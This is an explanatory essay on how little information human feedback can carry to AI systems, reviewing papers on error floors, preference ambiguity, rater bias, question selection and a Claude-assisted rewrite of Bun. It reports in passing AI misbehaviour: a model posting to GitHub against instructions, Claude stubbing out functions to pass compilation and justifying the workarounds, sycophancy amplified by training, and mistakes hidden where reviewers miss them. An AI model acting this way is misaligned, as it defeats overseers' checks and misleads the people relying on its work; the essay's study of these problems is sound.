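*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) claims more broadly that a system trained only on human signals keeps some error even with unlimited data and perfect training. It is also a preprint that names no journal or conference.

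The main theorem assumes that all information about the right answers comes through people, that training eventually finds a model that best fits the human signals, and that every such model is worse than the best possible one by at least some positive amount, γ. Under these assumptions, the trained model is also worse by at least γ.

The conclusion follows, but the third assumption already contains it. The theorem does not show when such a gap exists, which is what we would need to know. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes the gap to random labelling noise, distorted preferences and meaning lost when people express what they want. Random noise need not create a gap, because a majority vote over enough labels removes the noise if the mistakes are independent and each label is more likely to be right than wrong.

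Rodriguez Dominguez restates the result in six branches of theory, but these are not six independent confirmations. The versions based on operator theory and on PAC-Bayes bounds, the kind of limit Cao uses, also assume a gap from the start. The RLHF version is wrong as stated. It claims that optimising people's ratings must lead to a worse result if the bias in those ratings varies between behaviours. Suppose reply A is worth 1 to the owner and reply B is worth 0, but the owner rates them 2 and 0. The bias is 1 for A and 0 for B, yet optimising the ratings still selects the better reply.

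The information-theoretic version derives the gap from the data-processing inequality and rate-distortion theory instead of assuming it. If the human signal carries C bits about the right answer, the error can't be lower than the rate-distortion minimum for C bits. This calculation gave the 11% for the shop. This bound raises the same question as Cao's floor, because information from many labels can add up if they all depend on one intention.

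In the version based on causal inference, the error rate has a floor that doesn't depend on the amount of data. Suppose the owner rates replies that tell customers an item is in stock, without checking whether it is. The ratings are the same either way. If such items are in stock 70% of the time, an assistant that learns only from these ratings will be wrong in at least 30% of those cases, even after a million ratings. For two possible answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, the floor is the smaller of the two probabilities.

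So a narrow channel alone doesn't create a permanent error floor. If different right answers produce different signals, even noisy ones, the channel can convey them given enough uses. The floor is permanent when two right answers lead people to give exactly the same signals, because more of those signals won't tell the answers apart.

### What the experiments show

Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset and tested them on 300 more. In a second set-up, the score also included a small language model's estimate of each answer's probability. Human labels alone gave an accuracy of 0.40 to 0.44, and the best combinations gave 0.44 to 0.47. Rodriguez Dominguez presents these results as evidence of a floor on error.

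But each test asked which of two answers people preferred, so random guessing would score 0.5. Both set-ups did worse than that, and in the human-only results even the upper ends of the reported error margins were below 0.5. Reversing every prediction of the human-only models would have raised their accuracy to between 0.56 and 0.60. A lack of information should lower accuracy to 0.5 but not below it. A mistake in how the program read the labels or scores, or a difference between the training and test pairs, could produce results like these. Neither would be evidence of a limit on human supervision.

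A larger experiment used between 2,000 and 16,000 pairs. Accuracy with human labels alone rose from 0.35 to 0.46 for the largest model and mostly rose for the other two, with no clear levelling off. At 8,000 pairs, all three models did slightly better with human labels alone than with the combination. These results don't support the claim that the error has reached a floor that extra signals can lower.

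Another test used pairs of right and wrong solutions to GSM8K word problems. The score based on human supervision picked the right solution 69.6% of the time. Adding a second signal, whether the final answer matched the answer key, raised this to 98.3% with equal weights and to 100% when the second signal had at least three-quarters of the weight. Any scoring rule that relies heavily enough on the answer key will get every pair right.

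In a programming experiment, the signal for people's preferences came from a reward model trained on style, and the other signal was whether the code passed its tests. The tests alone provided enough information to identify the right program every time, but combining the two signals with equal weight gave an accuracy of only 0.481, the same as the style model alone. Rodriguez Dominguez traces this to the way the scores were rescaled before they were added.

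### When outside signals remove the floor

The more useful part of the paper is a condition for when signals from other sources help. Let Y be the right answer, S_H the human signal and S_A an outside signal, such as a database record or a test result. The outside signal adds information if

I(Y; S_A | S_H) > 0

that is, if it tells the learner something about the right answer that the human signal did not. The lowest achievable error then falls, unless extra information makes no difference at that point. The floor disappears if the outside signal settles everything that the human signal left open, which requires

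I(Y; S_A | S_H) = H(Y | S_H)

Access to the warehouse database meets this condition for the owner who never checks the stock, provided that the database is accurate.

An outside signal about the owner's wishes is harder to find. Suppose the owner has stated 20 of the 40 policies, and a file of past refund decisions shows the answers to 12 of the others. The assistant now has 32 bits, and Fano's floor for the whole set falls from 47.5% to 17.5%. If the file covers only policies the owner has already stated, it adds nothing. If a previous owner made the decisions, they may be a poor guide to what the present owner wants.

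Rodriguez Dominguez also argues that signals a model generates from the human data can smooth out some labelling noise but add no new information about the right answer, as the data-processing inequality implies.

### When one side makes finer distinctions

An owner who never checks the stock cannot react to a difference that the assistant can see. In his preprint on semantic rate-distortion, Nixon calculates how many bits it takes to make up for such a difference when one agent has more memory than the other.

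A message of R bits has 2ᴿ possible values. Suppose the receiver treats five situations as the same, but the sender would act differently in each. A 2-bit message has only four possible values, so at least two of the situations must share one, and the receiver cannot tell them apart. Nixon proves that some error remains whenever the receiver groups together more than 2ᴿ situations that the sender distinguishes, provided those situations occur.

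If all the situations are equally common, the critical rate is

log₂ (situations the sender distinguishes) − log₂ (situations the receiver distinguishes)

In Nixon's worked example, one agent distinguishes 781 classes of past observations and the other distinguishes 289. The critical rate for these two agents is about 1.43 bits per step, and in simulations the error fell sharply near that rate.

When some classes are much more common than others, far fewer bits can be enough. Nixon also calculates a more exact benchmark, the average uncertainty about the sender's class that remains once the receiver's class is known. In the same environment, this uncertainty was 0.29 bits per step when the agents acted at random and 0.08 when they acted nearly optimally, so 1.43 is not always the minimum. Nixon's formula for humans and AI systems still uses the simple difference of logarithms, without repeating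 the condition that all classes are equally common.

In another environment, RockSample, the sender distinguished 40 classes and the receiver seven. Error stayed above 0.73 at rates below the critical rate and fell only to 0.52 at higher rates. When the receiver had more than one memory state, the lowest error was 0.17 with two states and 0.11 with three. Here the receiver's memory seems to have mattered more than message size.

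Nixon's results assume that both agents respond to the same history of observations and that we can describe each one by a fixed number of memory states. Nixon acknowledges that the theory can't yet give a number for a real person and a real model, because nobody knows how many classes either distinguishes. Many of the distinctions may also not matter to the person, in which case nobody needs to send them.

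In Nixon's application to AI, the AI system is the sender and the person is the receiver, so his result limits how well the system can explain its finer distinctions to a supervisor, not how much the supervisor can tell the system. It affects instructions indirectly, because people can't give different feedback on situations that look the same to them. If the assistant distinguishes 1,024 equally common kinds of order and the owner distinguishes 64, the assistant has to send at least 4 bits about each order before the owner can respond to all the differences.

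### Agreement without a common prior

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, studies how much two or more agents have to communicate before they agree. Each agent starts with its own information and prior. They exchange messages until their estimates of an outcome's value differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) cites a result by Scott Aaronson that two agents with a common prior need at most 1/(δε²) messages, up to a constant factor, however many states the world could be in. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is on the order of 1,000 messages. Without a common prior, the bound grows with the number of possible states, D, and Nayebi's method takes up to about D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages.

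If every possible set of policies is a separate state, D is 1.1 trillion for the shop, but an owner who knows all the answers can send them in 40 bits. The first number is much larger because neither of Nayebi's agents has to know the true state, and they may have to reconcile the probabilities they give to every possible one. It is also an upper limit on what his method needs, so other methods may need less.

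To show that agreement is difficult, we need a lower limit. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, provides several. This version appeared in the proceedings of AAAI-26, a peer-reviewed conference, whereas the papers by Cao, Rodriguez Dominguez and Nixon are preprints. For M tasks and N agents, his most general result is that some cases require a number of bits at least proportional to

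M × N² × log(1/ε)

The number of bits grows quickly with the number of tasks and agents but slowly with accuracy. Doubling the number of tasks doubles the bits, and so does tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01. The formula doesn't give an exact number of bits for 40 policies because it doesn't specify the constant factor.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people need to agree on a small list of objectives. The proof establishes only that, for every method of communication, some tasks and priors require this many bits. Human values may or may not be among these worst cases. The number of bits becomes unmanageable only if M is enormous, and it could be much smaller if the objectives share a simple structure, as when two traits determine all of a shop's policies.

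Nayebi also proves a lower limit that does grow with the number of states:

M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε))

ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are, and is zero if they have a common prior. If ν is 0.001, the term that depends on D is a thousandth of what it would be at ν = 1. However, this limit covers only methods in which the agents first build a common prior in a particular way and each bit of a message changes its likelihood by at most a fixed factor, so it doesn't apply to an owner who simply lists the policies.

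Nayebi's agents are perfectly rational, and in this part of the analysis they also have unlimited computing power and exchange messages without errors. He regards this as a best case, since real people and systems would find agreement harder. That is reasonable for computing power and noise, but the proofs use worst-case tasks and priors, so everyday tasks could be easier than the limits suggest, even for less capable agents.

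A pretrained model may need fewer bits from any one person. But in a discussion of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a blog post that summarises the results, one participant argues that pretraining doesn't avoid the limit, because pointing to a concept takes few bits only when pretraining has already separated it from the alternatives. Another participant agrees but replies that some bits are much easier to obtain than others, and estimates that 30 trillion tokens of training text contain about 10¹⁵ bits. At 3 bits per token, the total is nearer 10¹⁴. Nayebi's limits count all the bits that the agents must exchange, regardless of who supplies them or when, so they don't show whether one person's share is too large.

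## When more bits do not help

A person can send more bits than it takes to specify an intention and still leave it ambiguous if people with different intentions would have sent the same signals. Extra bits also don't help when a system has the right bits but doesn't act on them.

### Three explanations for the same answers

To infer what someone wants from what they do, a learner needs an idea of how that person's wants lead to actions. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and produces a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function explain the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

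Mindermann and Armstrong then assume that the learner already knows the person's whole policy, so watching the person for longer can't teach it anything new. Even so, the learner can't recover the reward function.

Suppose the shop owner has answered all 40 questions about the shop's policies. At least three explanations fit the answers perfectly:

| How the owner chooses | What the owner wants | Result |
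|---|---|---|
| Rationally, by picking the answer with the highest reward | R, these 40 policies | The 40 answers |
| Anti-rationally, by picking the answer with the lowest reward | −R, the opposite of all 40 | The same 40 answers |
| By fixed habit, without any goal | Nothing | The same 40 answers |

If the assistant considered only the rational and anti-rational explanations, and thought them equally likely, the answers would carry 39 of the 40 bits. The missing bit determines whether the assistant gets every policy right or every policy wrong. Answering another thousand questions wouldn't supply it, and adding "I mean what I say" wouldn't either, because the anti-rational explanation fits that sentence too.

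The formula Jeon and colleagues use for human feedback, exp(β × reward), has the same ambiguity, because changing the sign of both β and the reward leaves every probability the same. Learners avoid the problem by taking β to be positive, which assumes that people tend to choose what they want. This assumption is sensible, but it doesn't come from the choices themselves.

Even the rational explanation in the table is a poor one for a real person, because it doesn't separate wishes from mistakes. It treats everything the owner does as exactly what they want, so if the owner ticked the wrong box by accident, the assistant would conclude that they wanted that box.

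### Why simplicity does not settle it

Behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function, because for each one there is a planner that fits the behaviour by ignoring the reward and always producing the observed policy. Mindermann and Armstrong add an earlier result about how badly a system can do without knowing the reward function. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function for which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

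When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, or program length. Their argument that this doesn't help runs as follows:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. Every explanation therefore contains the policy, and none can be much shorter than the policy itself.
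2. A few extra instructions turn the policy into any of the explanations in the table. For the rational one, the program gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, then picks the highest reward. These explanations are therefore about as short as any can be.
3. Two minus signs turn any explanation into its opposite. If a reasonable explanation exists, so does one of about the same length in which the person wants the reverse.
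4. A reasonable explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are, which makes it longer.

Human mistakes take many bits to specify. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to account for such differences. The explanations in the table do not have to, because they assume that the person is always right, is always wrong or has no goal.

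A simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit of length. If the reasonable explanation is 20 bits longer than the one without a goal, the prior makes the reasonable one about a million times less likely.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove the claims about the short explanations and the reversed one, provided that the program is written in a reasonable computer language. They only conjecture that the reasonable explanation is longer. They point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, that the order of questions can change how people judge their own values, and that nobody has yet found a simple formula for separating wishes from mistakes. This makes the conjecture plausible, but someone could still find a simple formula.

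### Enough bits, or the right ones?

Wentworth started a related dispute with his talk on AI alignment. In his summary of *The Big Picture of Alignment Talk Part 1*, he describes the central challenge as getting enough bits of information about human values to narrow a search to solutions compatible with them.

A commenter replied that such bits are plentiful, since pointing a camera at almost anything, or reading almost anything on the internet, gives some information about what people value. The commenter understood Yudkowsky to think that the hardest part is getting an advanced AI system to bring about any specified outcome at all. They argued that we have no way to use the bits until someone can do that.

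The reply was that these are the same problem. A bit is whatever halves a search space, so information we can't use to get closer to human values isn't information about human values.

The commenter objected that information only sets an upper limit on what a receiver can do. Two people with an excellent connection but no common language have a translation problem, not a shortage of information. The commenter also thought we could pick out human values exactly from all possible values and still not know how to give them, or any other values, to an advanced AI.

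Wentworth answered that Shannon's formula measures the amount of information, not what it is about. He said the difficulty was getting bits that are actually about human values, more than getting enough bits. When asked about requests that use concepts people and AI systems already share, as in his idea of alignment by default, he agreed that those requests wouldn't have to be about human values. They would still require a system that does what the request specifies.

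Both sides have a point, because we can measure information about the owner's policies in more than one place. Suppose the owner encrypts the row of 40 letters with a random key. An assistant with the key gets 40 bits about the policies, but one without it learns nothing about them from the same 40 characters. This supports Wentworth's view that a receiver can get a lot of data without getting information about values.

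But the assistant with the key may still ignore what it has decoded. We can check this by measuring the mutual information between the owner's policies and the assistant's actions. If the assistant would treat customers the same way whatever the policies were, the mutual information is zero, even if it can recite all 40. This is the commenter's problem, and a longer message from the owner would not solve it.

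### Random errors and shared errors

Ratings can also carry many bits about the wrong thing. As developers collect more labels, random mistakes tend to cancel out, but the system becomes more confident in any mistake that raters share.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers errors that raters share because they work under the same conditions. In its example, such a bias raises the probability of preferring one answer from 50% to 53%. With 100 labels, chance alone typically moves the result by about five percentage points, so the bias is hard to see. With 10,000 labels, chance moves it by only half a point, and the reward model learns the 53% as if it were a real preference.

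*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares random label errors with swaps between easily confused categories, at equal error rates. The researchers replaced some of the correct labels in a set of 2,818 examples with one kind of error or the other, then trained a text classifier called Laya and a simpler classifier on the same labels.

| Wrong labels | Type of error | Change in Laya's accuracy | Change in the simpler classifier's accuracy |
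|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Random | −3.4 points | −6.9 points |
| 20% | Confusable categories | −7.4 points | −10.1 points |
| 40% | Random | −8.7 points | −19.5 points |
| 40% | Confusable categories | Not tested | −35.1 points |

The researchers trained Laya only once for each condition and generated the errors artificially, so the exact figures may not carry over to human raters. But both classifiers did worse when the errors followed a pattern. Random errors are spread over many categories, so the right label still stands out, but errors between confusable categories all support the same wrong answer.

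Systematic labeling errors can hurt a learner more than random ones, even when they leave more information in the labels. Suppose there are ten equally common categories and 20% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, each label carries about 1.97 bits about the right category. If people confuse each category with only one other, each label carries about 2.60 bits, because it leaves only two possibilities. A learner that knew which categories people confuse could use the extra bits, but one that treats every label as correct can't.

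The same contrast appears when a model learns from its own answers. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) replaced correct labels with random numbers of the same length, and the models still performed well with up to 80% of the labels corrupted. Models trained on their own flawed answers did worse than models trained on randomly corrupted labels of similar accuracy. The explanation in *SIMIT* (2026) is that errors unrelated to the input leave the best solution unchanged over a wide range of error rates, whereas errors that match the model's existing mistakes reinforce them.

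Voting doesn't remove shared errors either, because it relies on independent mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote among 15 AI models. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among people who share a misconception would have the same problem.

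Random errors still do some harm. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped preferred and rejected answers at random before training two reward models. Swapping about 16% of the labels for one model and 33% for the other halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. With half the labels swapped, which leaves no information in them, the scores tended to favour longer answers rather than becoming random.

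Some consistent errors also do little harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a systematic shift in the ratings hardly affected how well a reward model performed on two standard tests. Biased ratings did more damage in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025), which simulated raters who consistently scored up to two points too high or too low. The system predicted scores much less accurately when half the raters were biased. The difference may lie in what each study measured. Adding two points to every score makes predictions of the scores wrong, but doesn't change which of two answers scores higher. A shared error is most harmful when it favours a particular kind of answer, because the reward model can learn to favour that kind.

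### How training magnifies a shared error

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user. In the idealised training they study, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

original probability × exp(strength × reward)

where the strength is how hard training pushes towards high rewards.

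Suppose a customer wrongly believes that the shop must refund them, and in 60% of comparisons raters prefer a reply that agrees with the customer over an accurate one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing reply scores about 0.41 points more than the accurate one. An assistant that agreed in 20% of such cases before training will agree in 27% after training at strength 1, 65% at strength 5 and 94% at strength 10. More labels from the same raters would only make the 0.41 estimate more precise.

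Training amplifies the raters' bias in this example but doesn't create it. If the assistant had almost never agreed with false claims to begin with, moderate training would have had little effect. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

Optimisation can also make a system's remaining mistakes harder to find. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do research under human review, training concentrates their mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Reviewers who see fewer mistakes may then overestimate how much the work has improved.

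### Modelling what the rater believed

If we know how a rater goes wrong, we can sometimes still learn from their feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses an example from 2017, in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback. A learner that treats this feedback as accurate will reward the hand for being in front of the ball. Lang and Forré propose interpreting the feedback as approval of what the person believed had happened, which was a successful grasp.

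They describe behaviour by its features, the properties that matter to the person. The feedback is then

feedback = sum over features of (how far the person believes the feature is present × how much they value it)

The true value of the behaviour has the same form, but it uses the degree to which each feature is actually present. If we know the person's feedback and beliefs, we can try to solve for how much they value each feature.

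The shop owner, who never checks the stock, might give 1 point to every reply that tells a customer an item is available, assuming that all these claims are true. A learner that takes the ratings at face value would give 1 point to true and false claims alike. A learner that models the owner's beliefs would conclude that true claims are worth 1 point and that the value of false claims is still unknown, because the owner never thought they were rating one. If the owner then discovers that one claim was false and rates it −5, this second learner has both values.

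Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when it leaves no ambiguity of this kind. A model is complete, for example, if the person's beliefs about what they have seen vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. A million more ratings of claims the owner believes would not provide this variety, but one rating of a claim the owner knows to be false would.

The proposal is theoretical and assumes that the learner knows exactly what the person believed and that the person can put a number on everything they see. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a full list of the features people think in. They prove that a less exact model of the person's beliefs can be enough, if it is complete and can represent everything the true one can. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large pretrained models but leave this to future work.

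Just knowing where feedback is unreliable may also help a learner. The preprint *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies feedback that is biased only in certain situations. A learner that is told which situations these are can get close to the best possible behaviour by concentrating its questions there and taking the majority answer. Someone still has to identify those situations, and the biased labels may not reveal them.

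### What people assume about one another

Despite Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, people infer one another's aims all the time. If we see someone patting their pockets in front of a locked door, we conclude that they want to get in and can't find their keys, not that they enjoy standing outside and are carrying out their plan perfectly.

Mindermann and Armstrong accept this. Their theorem also applies to people, so they infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour. If these assumptions are enough for people, they could also be enough for an AI system, and Mindermann and Armstrong suggest looking for the smallest sufficient set.

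An AI system would need, at a minimum, some account of which actions are mistakes. In a discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant suggested starting with how people say they want their lives to go. Another pointed out that this assumes people can be mistaken about anything except how they want their lives to go. The first replied that they were almost certainly mistaken about this in their own case. The second agreed that the assumption was wrong, but thought the result might still be close enough to be very good.

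Some of these assumptions take very few bits, and one bit is enough to rule out the anti-rational shop owner. Others have to settle harder cases. Suppose the owner gives late refunds to customers who shout, which could be a deliberate policy or a weakness the owner regrets. Watching a hundred more such refunds would confirm the habit without showing which it is. If the owner later says "I shouldn't have given in", that settles the question only for an assistant that trusts what people say on reflection more than what they do under pressure.

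Pretrained language models may already have much of what they need to make such judgments, because their training text is full of people explaining one another's behaviour. The theorem concerns a learner whose only prior is simplicity, so it doesn't show that a language model will fail. But the model would still have to act on those judgments, and because people explain behaviour differently, developers have to decide whose explanations to rely on.

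Assumptions about human error can be hard to check. A commenter on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, asked how anyone would set the fraction of human answers allowed to be wrong. Many of the questions that matter have no known right answers to compare people's answers with.

### Not received, misread or not followed

Suppose the owner writes "No refunds after 30 days", and the assistant gives a refund on day 35. The message may never have reached the assistant, in which case the owner should send it again. Or the assistant may have counted from the day of delivery, while the owner meant the day of purchase. Then the owner needs to add one bit to specify which date to use, because repeating the same words wouldn't help.

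The assistant may also have understood the rule and given the refund anyway, perhaps because its training rewarded it for pleasing customers. The owner can't tell from the refund alone whether the assistant misread the rule or ignored it. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk by a Google DeepMind researcher, a parent tells a child that they don't want to see anything on the floor when they return, and the child piles the toys on the bed. The child may have misunderstood, or may have known what the parent meant and found an easier way to do what the parent literally said.

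If a system already understands an instruction, explaining it again adds no information about what the person wants. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had posted to GitHub, a public code-sharing site, against instructions.

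## How to use scarce human input well and check that it was understood

People can tell an AI system only a limited amount, so they should spend their time on what it can't work out. The system can choose its questions carefully, or the person can write general principles, point to something that already exists, or put off decisions until they come up. The person then has to check whether the system understood and will act on what it understood.

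### Choosing what to ask

Suppose the shop assistant is certain of 30 policies and knows nothing about the other ten. It can cover those ten with ten questions if it asks only about them, but needs about 37 on average if it asks about all 40 in random order.

When the assistant is partly sure of many policies, it can rank questions by expected information gain, the average number of bits the answer will provide about what the person wants:

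gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | intention)

The information that a question is expected to give about a person's intention is the assistant's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the assistant already knew the intention. The remaining uncertainty is high when the person finds the question hard. The best questions therefore have answers that the assistant can't predict but the person finds easy to give.

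| Question to the owner | Assistant's uncertainty | Owner's uncertainty | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drafts the owner likes equally | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| A policy the assistant knows nothing about | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| A policy the assistant is already 95% sure of | 0.32 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.24 bits |

In the last two rows, the owner gives the wrong answer one time in a hundred.

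*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed that a robot that ignores the second term can ask questions people are unable to answer. If the robot thinks the right speed for fetching a plate could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, it might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The question splits the range in half, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. Under one popular method for choosing questions, even a choice between two identical movements gets the best possible score.

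They compared that method with expected information gain in two simulated tasks with 15 participants, and on a real robot with 12. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. The groups were small. The method also relies on a model of how people make mistakes, so a poor model would lead to poor questions.

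Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop asking questions. Each question carries a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops when the penalty for even the best remaining question exceeds the value of the information it would provide. The robot doesn't need to plan beyond the next question, because answers tend to add less as it learns more.

### Bits that affect the decision

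Some questions provide many bits about something that hardly matters. Suppose the assistant thinks the owner is equally likely to prefer "Hi" or "Dear" in emails, and is 95% sure that the owner wants to cancel a large order. A wrong greeting costs the shop 10 cents in goodwill, and a wrong cancellation costs $200. Asking about the greeting provides 1 bit and saves 5 cents on average. Asking about the order provides only 0.29 bits but saves $10 on average. If answering takes 50 cents' worth of the owner's time, only the second question is worth asking.

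*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that makes this comparison. It lists several guesses about what the user wants, simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and estimates how much asking would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

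They tested it on cooking tasks with simulated users who had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Without examples, the assistant satisfied 49.5% of new users' preferences, about as many as a system that always asked, while asking about one-eleventh as many questions. When it also saw examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56.0%. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The examples contained nothing about the new users, so the extra 6.5 points came from a better prior. The best version still missed more than two-fifths of the simulated users' preferences.

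A question can also fail because the person can't answer it. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) tested models that could ask a simulated user questions before a long search task. When a model could ask only one question, 60% to 70% of the replies were "unknown". Allowing more questions made it less likely that the model learned nothing, but the extra questions helped only if the model moved on to points the user could answer. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) introduces a benchmark for related problems, such as answering too early or continuing to ask questions after the meaning is clear.

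Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model better at asking questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at its higher reasoning settings. They suggest that it spent the extra effort composing a better answer rather than checking whether it had understood the request.

### Asking while the work goes on

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, argue that the common practice of collecting human feedback first and deploying the system afterwards works badly over long periods. In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions. It has to learn what each action leads to and how much the person likes the result, but it never sees its score. It can ask the person at any time, and each question lowers the score by one point.

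An agent that asks only at the start may settle on the wrong action and never find out, so its total loss, on average, grows in proportion to time. The same happens to an agent that keeps asking at fixed intervals, because it loses a point with every question. Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, never asks, because losing a point means that asking is never the best action in itself.

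Information-directed sampling avoids these problems by minimising

(expected loss)² / information gained

Suppose the shop assistant would lose 0.3 points on average and gain 0.02 bits by guessing a policy, but would lose 1 point and gain 0.7 bits by asking the owner. The ratio of squared loss to information gained is 4.5 for guessing and about 1.4 for asking. The method can also choose at random between the two actions, and the ratio is lowest if the assistant asks about 37% of the time. Later, the assistant might lose only 0.02 points and gain 0.001 bits by guessing, while asking would still lose it 1 point and provide only 0.1 bits. It should then almost never ask.

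In simulations with 16 actions, Jeon and Van Roy found that this method's losses grew roughly with the square root of time, so running four times as long only doubled them. Agents that first explored for 3,200 or 16,000 steps still often missed the best action. The model is deliberately simple, with preferences that never change and the same penalty for every question. But the results support asking questions throughout a system's life, mostly near the start.

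### Writing principles for a model to apply

A person can write down general principles for a model to apply, instead of answering questions one at a time. Anthropic introduced one such method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers to fit written principles, then judged which of two answers fitted a principle better. These judgments replaced human labels for harmlessness, but people still labelled helpfulness. Developers have since written much longer charters for their models.

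Suppose the shop owner writes 200 words of principles, and a model uses them to label 100,000 pairs of replies. At three minutes a pair, labeling them would take the owner 5,000 hours. Like a reward model's scores, the labels can't contain more information about what this owner wants than the roughly 1,200 bits in the principles. The model works out what a phrase such as "be generous to loyal customers" means in thousands of cases, which the owner has no time to do.

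A misreading spreads just as widely. If the owner uses "regular customer" to mean someone who has placed at least five orders, and the model takes it to mean someone who has been a customer for more than a year, every label that depends on the difference will be wrong in the same way. The owner could read hundreds of ordinary labels without noticing, because most regular customers meet both definitions. The label for a customer who joined last month and has already ordered six times would reveal the mistake. The owner should therefore check labels for cases where plausible readings of a principle lead to different answers.

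Large groups of human raters also need written principles. A commenter on the blog post *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* says Google uses a 200-page handbook to train thousands of people to rate search results. At 400 words a page, the handbook would carry about 480,000 bits. It contains most of what the raters learn about what Google wants, and their labels show how it applies to particular searches.

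### Pointing to something that already exists

Sometimes the person can point to an existing object that already contains most of what they want. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that up to 64 copies of Claude, working at once under his supervision, finished in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. This is his own account, and he works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells access to Claude.

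Sumner could point Claude to the old code with a short instruction instead of typing out the information it contained. At 40 bits a line, the figure used earlier for pseudocode, the code contains roughly 21 million bits. Typing that much at 10 bits per second would take about 600 hours. Even at 16 hours a day, Sumner could have typed only about 6 million bits in the 11 days.

The old code specified most of what the new program should do and how its parts should fit together. Bun's tests provided a separate check and were written in TypeScript, so they could run on either version. They made more than a million individual checks on each of the three platforms for which Sumner gives figures. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor because it let the agents automate much of the work. When a test failed, an agent could look for the mistake without asking Sumner.

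Sumner still had to supply the information missing from both the code and the tests. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. At 10 bits per second, he could convey at most 108,000 bits in three hours, about 0.5% of the estimate for the old code. He then watched the process and corrected it for most of the 11 days.

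One of Sumner's instructions went wrong. He asked Claude to get all the parts of the program to compile, and Claude replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which would compile but didn't do the work of the originals. Claude also began writing long comments to justify its workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped a few hours later.

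The tests were not a complete specification either. The new version passed all of them before Sumner merged it, with none skipped or deleted, but it still had 19 known regressions (things that used to work and then broke). Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a Zig check contained an instruction that always ran. The Rust equivalent drops the whole check, including the instruction, from the version that users receive, so a literal translation lost the original behaviour, and the tests did not detect the difference.

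An existing object can also pass on its mistakes. The agents copied at least one error from the old code that could make the program read one place past the end of a list. Sumner wanted the new version to have fewer memory errors, which the old code couldn't specify because it was the source of them. For that, he relied partly on Rust's rules, which prevent many such errors.

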